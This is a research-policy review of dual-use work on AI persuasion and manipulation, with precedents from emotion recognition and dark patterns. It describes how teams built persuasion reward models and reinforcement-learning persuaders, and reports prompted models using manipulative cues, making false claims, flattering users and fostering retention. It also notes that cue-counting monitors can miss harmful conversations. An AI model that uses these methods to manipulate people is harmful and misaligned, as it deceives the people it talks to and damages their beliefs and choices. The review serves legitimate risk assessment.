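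## Persuasion experiments: measuring a risk or building the ability

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model to persuade people and measure whether it succeeds. They usually do this so that governments and companies will know when models become dangerously persuasive. But a record of what changed people's minds can also be used to build a more persuasive model, and some teams have built one to measure the risk.

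### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The team came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The three experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, or 76,977 participants when people are counted once for each experiment they joined.

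Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. They then discussed it with a model for two to ten turns and rated it again. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing that goal. In the later experiments, a control group chatted with GPT-4o about subjects like cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

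In conversations averaging nine minutes, GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than it did with a 200-word message, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

### How the team built a reward model

The first experiment had left the researchers with thousands of conversations and a record of how each participant's opinion had changed. They used these to build a reward model for persuasion:

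1. They took 56,283 conversations and cut each one off after every turn, so that a single conversation supplied several unfinished examples.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o, through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, to read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the participant's opinion would end up moving. It also learned to predict the participant's next reply and later ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from memorising quirks of its examples.
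3. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This works like a fraudster choosing among drafts, except that the scorer predicts belief change instead of recognising manipulation. The method added 2.32 points, about a third, to an average effect of 7.3 on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

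Summaries of this result usually omit that the small model's gain came from having GPT-4o choose its replies. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says very small models can match huge commercial ones after fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that reward modelling lifted a small open model to that level. But fine-tuning the open models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Somebody with only a laptop could run the small model but not GPT-4o, and would need to train a smaller judge, which nobody has yet tested in this role.

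### What training taught that prompting would not have

Each participant's model also received one of eight prompts. The basic one told it to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or concentrate on facts and evidence. Researchers can therefore use the experiments to compare training a model to be persuasive with prompting it, which takes fewer resources.

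| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | +3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of the basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

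The rows come from different sets of models, so only large gaps between them are informative. Still, a one-paragraph prompt increased persuasion about as much as a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations. For commercial models, the prompt increased it much more than the reward model did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from.

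The reward model chose among replies written under the same prompt, so its gain came on top of the prompt's. It might gain more by choosing among replies written under different prompts. This added gain is the best argument for building a persuader to measure the risk. A test that uses only prompts shows what an attacker could do with little effort, and a government may need to know what a more diligent one could do. The reward model results showed that a safeguard on commercial models would not be enough, because somebody could close much of the gap by combining an open model with a good reward model.

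The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points, but it did not show why the replies it chose worked. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise facts, since the prompts that produced the most checkable claims also persuaded best, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure from comparing prompts to a different method, but the reward model was probably responding to something else as well. A persuader can use the model without knowing what that was, but an overseer would want to know so that it could warn people.

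The more useful lessons for overseers came from measurement alone. One is that a model can become more persuasive without anyone building it to persuade. OpenAI's ordinary updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 increased its persuasive effect by more than the 3.19 points the study predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also reduced the share of its claims that were accurate by 12.5 percentage points. Without such an experiment, people outside OpenAI would have had little chance of noticing these changes.

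Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The prompt that asked for facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and the reward model cut it by 2.2 percentage points for the open models. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models more persuasive, because the largest Llama model made more of them when told to make up information but was no more persuasive. A company could therefore probably make its assistant more truthful without making it much less persuasive, and a fact-checker would remove only part of the risk.

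Combining the best model, prompt and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. An overseer could watch for such a large number of claims without inferring what anyone is thinking.

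### Why personalisation mattered so little

Personalisation is the part of the study closest to theory of mind. Some models received the participant's opinion and stated reasons, and some also received age, education, party and other details. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across all methods, on top of 8.5 without it, and no single method added more than one point.

This agrees with the MindGames results, and suggests that better mental-state modelling would help a political campaigner less than a better prompt would. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and a short chat about tax policy is a poor model of a fraudster spending weeks on one lonely pensioner. Knowing that she has a grandson may matter much more to the fraudster than knowing which party she votes for.

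The result also affects which studies of personalised persuasion are worth funding. Studies using three methods and tens of thousands of participants have already produced a small, fairly precise estimate for political opinions, so another of the same kind would add little for overseers. A study of fraud or loneliness could add much more but would be harder to run ethically.

### What the team released

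Hackenburg and colleagues published the analysis code, aggregated data, every prompt and a description of how they trained the reward model. They withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. The reward model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, so nobody could download its weights.

The team withheld the conversations to protect privacy, but they were also the part that would have helped a persuader most. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time, which a small group would struggle to pay for. The published method is easier to recreate, because choosing the best of several replies is a standard technique. The prompts are easier still, though knowing that asking for facts works better than storytelling saves a campaign some trial and error.

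An established fraud gang may not need the conversations. It already has records of its own calls and knows which victims paid, so it could label those calls without recruiting anybody. The recipe could be more useful to it than the data.

A sensible funder would pay for the experiment in stages. The first stage would test existing models with different prompts. The funder would pay to train a persuader only if the result could change a decision that the first stage had left open, such as whether to restrict the fine-tuning of commercial models. In that case, the team would first agree to keep the scorer and the conversations on its own systems.

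### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a model without training it to persuade. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

The researchers split participants into three groups. One read cards that favoured one side, such as reasons to support a policy. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to a side. For one of these two, the researchers prompted the model to use particular manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they prompted it not to deceive anybody or invent facts.

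The study measured actions as well as opinions. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The funds and groups were fictional, which participants learned from a video at the end.

A second model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, but only in the policy studies, where the researchers had tested the checker. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it did not. Gemini still had a hidden goal in the second case, so the 8.8% is closer to what one might expect from a sales assistant told by its owner which product to push than to the rate in everyday use.

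Using more cues didn't reliably make the model more successful. In public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards did, but the manipulative version did no better than the other. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held, but not at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. In health, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did, and the other version strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

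Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while casting doubt on a person's surroundings and vilifying outsiders correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that a manipulation classifier would be a poor way to find effective drafts, and that overseers who rely on a program that counts cues could pass a harmful conversation.

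Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a model manipulates people separately from how well the manipulation works, as safety researchers separate propensity from capability. They also warn against assuming that results from one setting hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A team that tested scam warnings only in Britain would know little about how they work in India.

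King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to repeat the studies. These give overseers an experiment to run on the next model, but they are of little use to a fraudster because they describe how to measure influence on people and include no model trained to persuade. On this report's criteria, that is a better balance than Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model offers. However, Google's researchers only prompted the model, so they can't say how persuasive it would become if somebody trained it to persuade.

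### The path of Anthropic's persuasion data

Once data is released, what happens to it depends on people other than those who collected it. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* described an early attempt to track the risk as models improved. The researchers wrote 56 claims on subjects where opinions had not yet hardened, such as rules for space exploration. People and Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words supporting these claims. The 3,832 participants each rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated the claim again.

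Arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, persuaded people about as well as arguments written by humans. The prompt that produced the most persuasive arguments allowed the models to make up facts. The researchers worried that others might use persuasive models for disinformation, and released the claims, arguments and scores so that other people could build on the work.

Han and colleagues used discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, to train their ToMAP persuaders. They then tested whether the skill carried over to new subjects, using Anthropic's claims and those from a third collection. The Qwen persuader moved its simulated opponent 15.8 points on Anthropic's claims, compared with 5.7 before training and 7.6 for GPT-4o.

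Anthropic made its dataset to warn of a risk, and Han and colleagues used it to demonstrate progress in creating that risk. The practical harm was probably small. They used the claims to test the persuader, not to train it, and could easily have written 56 controversial claims of their own. They also did not need the ratings, which were the expensive part to collect. Anthropic had reported that models' judgements of persuasiveness did not match people's well, so a score against a simulated opponent on the same claims is weak evidence of how the persuader would affect the people Anthropic had studied.

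The ratings could have been more dangerous as training data, but there are few of them. If each participant rated one argument and each argument got three ratings, they cover about 1,300 arguments, roughly a fortieth of the number of conversations used to train Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model. They would also be a noisy training target, because each argument would have only three ratings and most people moved by one point or not at all.

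*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned datasets of people persuading each other into environments for reinforcement learning, and even small models became much more persuasive. A funder can limit this kind of reuse by asking teams to release the claims openly, since anybody could write them, and to require an application for access to the human responses.

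Han and colleagues made their code public but promised to release their models carefully, with guidelines against malicious use. Because the training took so few resources, others can use the code to reproduce most of what restricting the models would protect.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich also ran an experiment on ChangeMyView without telling its users. Over about four months from November 2024, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in reply to strangers' opinions. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, and told users in April 2025.

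Some of the replies were personalised using details such as age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which a second model guessed from each target's past posts. On ChangeMyView, people award a delta to a reply that has changed their view. According to the researchers' draft paper, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from a model fine-tuned on comments that had previously won deltas 9%. Ordinary human comments earned one about 3% of the time.

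As in Hackenburg and colleagues' work, personalisation hardly helped, and copying successful examples was not an easy way to become more persuasive. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human figure comes from ordinary commenters, not from people recruited to persuade under the same conditions. The experiment did have one advantage over paid surveys, because it targeted people who were arguing about things they cared about, in a place where they chose to be.

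That realism came from deceiving the targets. An ethics committee had reviewed the project, but they could not refuse to take part, and a person who had confided in a supposed rape survivor could not take back what they had shared. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The draft had already circulated, so persuaders could use its findings, but other scientists never got a peer-reviewed paper to examine.

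OpenAI had already used a safer design to test its models against the same forum. It showed paid evaluators an original post with either a human or an AI reply and asked how persuasive the reply was. Nobody on the forum received a message. This design measures how persuasive evaluators find an argument rather than whether it changes the poster's mind, but a funder could reasonably accept that limitation. Han and colleagues also urge researchers not to run persuasion experiments on people who don't know they are talking to an AI.

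Consent doesn't remove every problem. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments agreed to take part and learned afterwards that the model had been trying to persuade them. But about a fifth of the claims they had read were inaccurate, and the debriefing didn't say which. Since part of the effect lasted a month, some people probably kept a belief that rested on a false claim. A funder could ask teams to send each participant a corrected version of their conversation. The automated fact-checking in that study would have made this affordable.

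### How the developers' frameworks diverged

Large AI companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion from its first version in December 2023. When the company assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, it rated persuasion medium and every other category low.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm is severe and either sudden or irreversible. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' study dates from about three weeks before that change.

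Google went the other way and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. In March 2026, King still described the level as exploratory and presented Akbulut and colleagues' studies as the basis for testing Gemini 3 Pro against it. Both companies have revised these frameworks before, so a funder who relies on either position should check the current text.

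There is a fair case for each choice. Persuasion rarely causes a sudden catastrophe, and a company that sees its users' accounts can act against a scam or propaganda campaign after it starts, which supports OpenAI's approach. But investigations catch misuse only when it leaves a recognisable trace, and GPT-4o became more persuasive through a change in the model, without any user having to misuse it. A tracked category at least obliges someone to measure each new model, though it also gives the company a reason to play down the results, because a high score could delay a release.

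The difference affects which measurements a grant would add. Google already pays for studies of its own models, so funding another would add little. If a developer has stopped tracking persuasion, an independent test of its model might be the only one outsiders can see. Neither framework covers a fraudster who combines someone else's open model with a scorer trained on his own calls.

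## Two precedents: emotion recognition and dark patterns

Most research on machine social reasoning is only a few years old, so it is too early to check funders' forecasts about it against what happened. Two older fields offer a rough substitute. Emotion recognition, part of affective computing, tries to make computers infer feelings from faces, voices and bodies. Its founder hoped to help pupils and, later, autistic people, but advertisers bought it first. Research on dark patterns, interface designs that steer people against their own interests, described tricks that any shop could copy, but regulators have also used it.

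### Emotion recognition and its buyers

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT's Media Lab, named affective computing in 1995. In *Affective Computing*, she imagined a computer piano teacher that would notice a pupil's frustration and slow the lesson down. She also suggested measuring how visitors felt in a bank and comparing that with how they felt in a competitor's. When a student asked whether people should leave the subject alone, she replied that the worst outcome might be malicious manipulation of emotions, which was already common in marketing and politics. Her reply is close to the argument that a harm will happen anyway. But she also proposed, as a safeguard, that a computer that reads people's emotions should show them what it has read.

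By 1999 Picard's group was also working on autism. *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) described a trial in which autistic children aged three to seven watched short videos and picked up the stuffed dwarf that stood for the right emotion. Blocher's thesis on the trial, *Affective social quest (ASQ)*, reported that some children got better at matching emotions and that one carried the skill over to life at home. Picard's paper also described glasses that could sense a furrowed brow while someone in a focus group read a packaging label. A reviewer who asked who could use the results first would have found market research in both papers.

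Companies that sponsored the Media Lab paid for the early work with "no strings attached", Picard recalled in *Affective Computing: From Laughter to IEEE* (2010). Much later, the US National Science Foundation funded work on tutoring and autism. The foundation had at first rejected a joint proposal by Picard and Rana el Kaliouby as too ambitious, according to Hackford's *Reading Your Face* (2020), but the two built a prototype anyway. It was a pair of glasses with a camera that told the wearer, through an earpiece, when the person opposite was bored or confused.

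Other industries noticed, and the lab's director urged the two to start a company. They founded Affectiva in 2009 and dropped the glasses. Investors liked the technology's potential in market research and advertising, and the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble became an important early partner. By 2014, according to MIT News, Affectiva's software monitored volunteers through their webcams as they viewed advertisements. In a study for the food company Mars, some 1,500 people watched more than 200 advertisements, and Affectiva combined their reactions with a survey to predict sales. The company eventually raised $53 million from investors that included the advertising group WPP.

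| Use | First described | State in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching that responds to frustration | 1995 | Pilot work in online learning |
| Measuring customers' reactions | 1995 | On sale, with Kellogg, Unilever and Mars as clients |
| Helping autistic people read emotions | 1999 | Games that app developers might build |

Employers bought similar software. HireVue, which runs video job interviews, scored applicants partly on their facial movements until 2020.

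The table shows a long delay before the protective uses arrived, but little about harm. Somebody who agrees to be filmed watching a chocolate advertisement loses almost nothing, and el Kaliouby has insisted that people must opt in. The public grants supported research for autistic people but didn't create a buyer for the result, whereas advertisers were ready to pay as soon as the software worked. A funder could have shortened the delay by paying for a finished product as well as a prototype.

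Companies did develop protective uses where someone would pay for them. Picard co-founded a second company, Empatica, which makes wearable health sensors, according to MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind W. Picard*. Smart Eye, a Swedish company whose cameras monitor drivers for drowsiness, bought Affectiva in 2021.

### What a face can show

Software like Affectiva's infers feelings from facial movements such as a smile or a furrowed brow. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that the link between faces and feelings is much looser than such software requires. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett explains that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't.

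Scowling without anger is as much a problem as anger without scowling. Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 25% of those moments and in 5% of the others. Then 1.25% of all moments are angry scowls and 4.75% are other scowls, so a program that reads every scowl as anger would be right about one time in five. Most scam warnings are false for the same reason. The program would also miss three-quarters of the angry moments. Only the 25% is Barrett's figure, and the others are invented.

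Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study that used photographs of actors, who are experts at showing emotion. The actors showed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and similar expressions didn't reliably go with one emotion. Better software for reading faces can't fully solve this, because the information often isn't in the face. Programs that also use the voice and the situation may do better.

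Errors of this kind hurt protective uses more than commercial ones. Suppose 70% of viewers enjoy one advertisement and 50% enjoy another, and the software reads each face correctly 75% of the time. It will report about 60% and 50%, and with 300 viewers for each it will nearly always rank the two correctly. An autistic man wearing the glasses relies on readings of individual faces, and one in four would mislead him. An advertiser can therefore use a technology years before it is good enough for the people it was meant to help. The same may be true of mental-state modelling, since a fraudster who calls thousands of people also needs only to be right on average.

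### The European ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble mentions doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, so the arguments of critics like Barrett seem to have reached legislators.

The ban is narrow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply it to recruitment, and to a call centre that tracks its employees' anger. But a call centre may track its customers' emotions, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. The ban also excludes systems that detect fatigue in pilots, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion.

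Under these rules, a school couldn't use Picard's responsive tutor if it watched pupils' faces for frustration, although a company could sell an online language course that did. An aid for an autistic pupil would probably qualify for the medical exception. The rules don't restrict emotion recognition in advertising, which paid for much of the technology. Legislators had a good reason to treat schools and workplaces differently, since pupils and employees can't easily refuse and shoppers usually can. But these late, broad rules restricted one of the field's original protective aims along with the harmful uses.

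The ban also does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because it applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. It would not stop an employer from using a language model to look for resentment in staff messages, and much of the research in theory of mind would also fall outside it. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply.

### Dark patterns: from a name to a count

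The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 and began collecting cases on a website. Typical examples are a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero, and a button for refusing an offer that reads "No thanks, I like paying full price". Academics later developed their own classifications. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer reviewed 20 papers in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) and found that most of the work described and sorted bad designs without a shared account of what made them bad.

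*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) was the first large count of dark patterns. The researchers wrote a program that chose products on shopping websites, put them in the basket, and saved the text from about 53,000 product pages. The program grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 of 11,286 sites (11.1%). The true share is probably higher, because the method missed tricks that rely on colour or layout. They also found 22 companies that sold dark patterns to shops as ready-made software.

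The team published the text of the dark patterns it found, and *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022) turned that text into a dataset for training programs to detect dark patterns automatically. A seller could also have copied the phrases, but would have gained very little because they were already in use in shops.

### How much dark patterns change what people do

Dark patterns could be common without being effective, so Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them in an experiment on nearly 2,000 American adults. The sample resembled the country's online population in age, race, education and region. Participants thought they were taking a survey about privacy. At the end, the survey offered them an identity theft protection plan, which they believed they would have to pay for. Nobody was charged, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

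The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a choice between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". The third group saw aggressive ones, including several pages of warnings that they had to sit through before they could decline.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 2.3 times |
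| Aggressive | 41.9% | 3.7 times |

*Dark Patterns*, an article from the University of Chicago Law School, where Strahilevitz works, gives the last ratio as more than four, which these percentages don't support. The mild version may be more worrying than the aggressive one because it more than doubled sign-ups without much backlash, while the aggressive one made people angry, which could drive customers away. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild version.

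In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tricks and found that hiding information in small print, confusing questions and obstacles to refusing were among the most effective. A dishonest shop could use this ranking, but large shops don't need it because they can show different versions of a page to different visitors and see which sells more. About 110 visitors per version are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 11.3% from one of 25.8%, and a busy website gets that many in minutes. Regulators had no such data, so the experiment was more useful to them than to the shops they regulate.

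### From the research to the Amazon case

The California attorney general's website hosts a 2019 draft of the paper by Luguri and Strahilevitz, and Strahilevitz (2022), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, presented the experiments to the state's new privacy agency. Under the privacy law that California voters approved in 2020, an agreement obtained through dark patterns doesn't count as consent.

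In the biggest enforcement case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it tricked people into joining its Prime subscription service and made leaving needlessly difficult. Amazon's internal documents often referred to "accidental" sign-ups, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), and employees had asked executives to fix the problem.

The two sides settled on 25 September 2025, the second day of a trial scheduled for 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, capped at $51 each (Fortune, 2025). The average refund is about $43, less than three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Amazon must also let people cancel by the same method they used to join, and an independent monitor will check that it does.

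The FTC relied on a 2010 subscription law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. It requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC therefore had to prove only that customers hadn't properly agreed, not that a design counted as a dark pattern.

It is hard to tell how much the academic research contributed. EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) traces the case to designs that EPIC, a privacy group, had highlighted with European and American consumer organisations more than four years earlier. Like Brignull, those groups had documented one company's screens step by step. With that record and Amazon's own documents, the FTC could probably have brought the case without the crawl or the experiments. The research may have mattered more by making dark patterns a familiar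 subject for regulators.

### DarkBench: the idea moves to chatbots

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of dark patterns to language models in *DarkBench*. They wrote prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour, had models write more in the same style, and gave the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models from five companies. Three of the 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged all the answers, including their own.

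| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Making the developer's own products look better | 29% |
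| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% |

The average across all categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, so the companies' training choices probably matter.

These rates don't show how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. The example prompt for user retention comes from a lonely person who asks the chatbot to be a friend for a while, and a kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern. The rates also count harmful essays written on request, which are a real problem but don't steer the user against their wishes. The sycophancy prompts include one from a user who thinks the Earth is flat, which is a much easier test than the two-sided quarrels in ELEPHANT.

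The judging is also less reliable for some categories. The three judges agreed closely with human annotators on harmful generation, with a kappa of 0.90 or more, but on sneaking kappa was only 0.42 to 0.56. In a second set of judgements in the appendix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of sneaking is 36%, compared with 84% in the main results. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so a funder would need new measurements in any case.

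The shopping crawl produced a list of things that shops had already done, whereas DarkBench consists of prompts and judges that can score any model's answers, so a developer can use those scores to train a model. Kran and colleagues recommend doing this to remove dark patterns and acknowledge that somebody could do it to increase them. A company that wanted lonely users to keep coming back could use the retention score as a training target, much as a fraudster could use a manipulation classifier to choose drafts.

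### Why sellers took up one field and regulators the other

The clearest difference between the two cases is whether the likely users already had what the research found. Advertisers couldn't measure the feelings of hundreds of viewers second by second until somebody built the software, and they had the money to buy it. Shops already knew which designs worked, so the dark-pattern research mainly informed people outside the shops. When funders consider who could use a result first, it helps to check who already has it.

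The form of the output also mattered. Affectiva sold a tool, which does the same job for anyone who buys it. Mathur and colleagues and Brignull produced catalogues, which are most useful to people who want to recognise a trick or prove that it was used. The catalogues were also useful because there was a law to enforce. The FTC could apply a 2010 subscription law to Amazon, while the EU's ban on inferring emotions came 30 years after Picard's report, when the software had been on sale for more than a decade.

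The contrast is less clear than this suggests. The Amazon settlement came fifteen years after Brignull named dark patterns, and *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, still describes the tricks as pervasive and their regulation as badly underdeveloped. According to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*, Amazon said that the settlement largely matched what it had already been doing for several years. The company took in more than $12 billion from subscriptions in one quarter of 2025, so the settlement equals about nineteen days of that revenue. In one experiment in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, three interventions meant to protect shoppers from four dark patterns also had uneven results.

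Emotion recognition has uses beyond selling, since it led to health sensors and may help keep tired drivers awake. The two fields differed in their customers, outputs and laws, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

Comparisons within each field are a little more informative. In both fields, businesses bought tools, while descriptions helped regulators. Companies bought emotion recognition software, while the review by Barrett and colleagues, which is closer to a catalogue, supported the case for a ban. Shops bought ready-made timers and messages from the 22 suppliers, while regulators used the descriptions of dark patterns. This suggests that a funder should look more closely at what a project will produce than at its field. The scam-call team would produce both a tool and a description. It could publish the description of the callers' methods for banks and the police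 while keeping tighter control of the classifier.

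## How funders and programmes have chosen

Advertisers shaped emotion recognition because they were the first to be willing to pay for it. Charities, AI companies and government agencies provide most of the money for research on machine social reasoning. Several publish their funding criteria, and some also publish their awards, so outsiders can compare the two.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's policy

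The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to it. The foundation's written policy on dual-use skills, called "differential progress", is to advance skills that raise social welfare in many settings, relative to skills that also help a system deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

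Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this policy in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), a seminar the foundation hosted. Their examples were the ability to understand others, which also makes it easier to deceive them, and the ability to make binding commitments. If a landlord's AI agent can bind itself to a promise, the tenant can trust a repayment plan it proposes. But the landlord can also bind the agent to evict her unless she pays an extra £500, which makes the threat believable.

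Clifton and Martin wanted skills that raise welfare "robustly", which is stricter than raising it on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better persuasion raises two people's combined welfare by 6 points when their interests mostly agree and lowers it by 4 when one can exploit the other. If the two situations are equally common, the average gain is 1 point. A tool that checks whether somebody kept a promise might raise welfare by 1 point in both situations. Its average gain would stay at 1 point however common each situation was, but persuasion would do net harm once more than 60% of situations were exploitable. Real numbers would be hard to get. Clifton and Martin said that the foundation needed a rigorous way to define and measure differential progress, and they presented only early work towards one.

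The foundation's later guidance is more specific. *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives high priority to two areas, the capabilities and the propensities that affect cooperation. For capabilities, the foundation writes in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* that it is particularly likely to fund metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses. A test of how well a model guesses what a bidder doesn't know would not do this, because an honest adviser and an exploitative seller would score equally well. Also counting how often the model corrects the bidder's mistake would separate the two. The foundation also offers to fund research on how far differential development is possible, so it evidently still regards its policy as partly unproven.

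*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* warns that a funder of kind AI might mistakenly support agents that always cooperate. Such agents are easy to exploit, so hardly anybody would deploy them. The foundation therefore wants propensities that still produce good outcomes when some other agents are exploiters.

### What the foundation has paid for

The lists in Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) and Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) contain seventeen grants in total, five of which deal directly with the social skills discussed here.

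| Subject | University | Amount | What the team planned to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Cornell | $123,682 | A definition of intent, and ways for agents to signal their intentions |
| Explaining actions by simulating alternatives | Stanford | $500,000 | Models of how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another |
| Negotiation by language models | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | A test of negotiation, deception, modelling of others and moral reasoning |
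| Emergent norms | Washington | $293,574 | Simulated societies that show which norms self-interested agents develop |
| Coercive capabilities | Uppsala | 639,830 Swedish kronor (about $65,000) | Measures of the skills behind coercion, and a model of the risks |

The four American grants come to $1.37 million, or a little over two-fifths of what the foundation had awarded by December 2024.

The Cornell project fits the policy well, because inferring intentions probably helps overseers more than persuaders. It also covers ways for agents to reward or punish each other based on how reliable their signals were, which should discourage lying.

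The Stanford researchers planned to show people simulated agents that help or obstruct one another and ask for their judgements. They expected the judgements to depend on what an agent caused and what its actions reveal about its intentions. A computer can estimate what the agent caused by simulating what would have happened otherwise. In the landlord's case, it would simulate whether the tenant would have kept her flat if he had never sent the letter. This mostly helps people who have to assign responsibility afterwards, though a fraudster could also use a model of what people see as helpful to look helpful.

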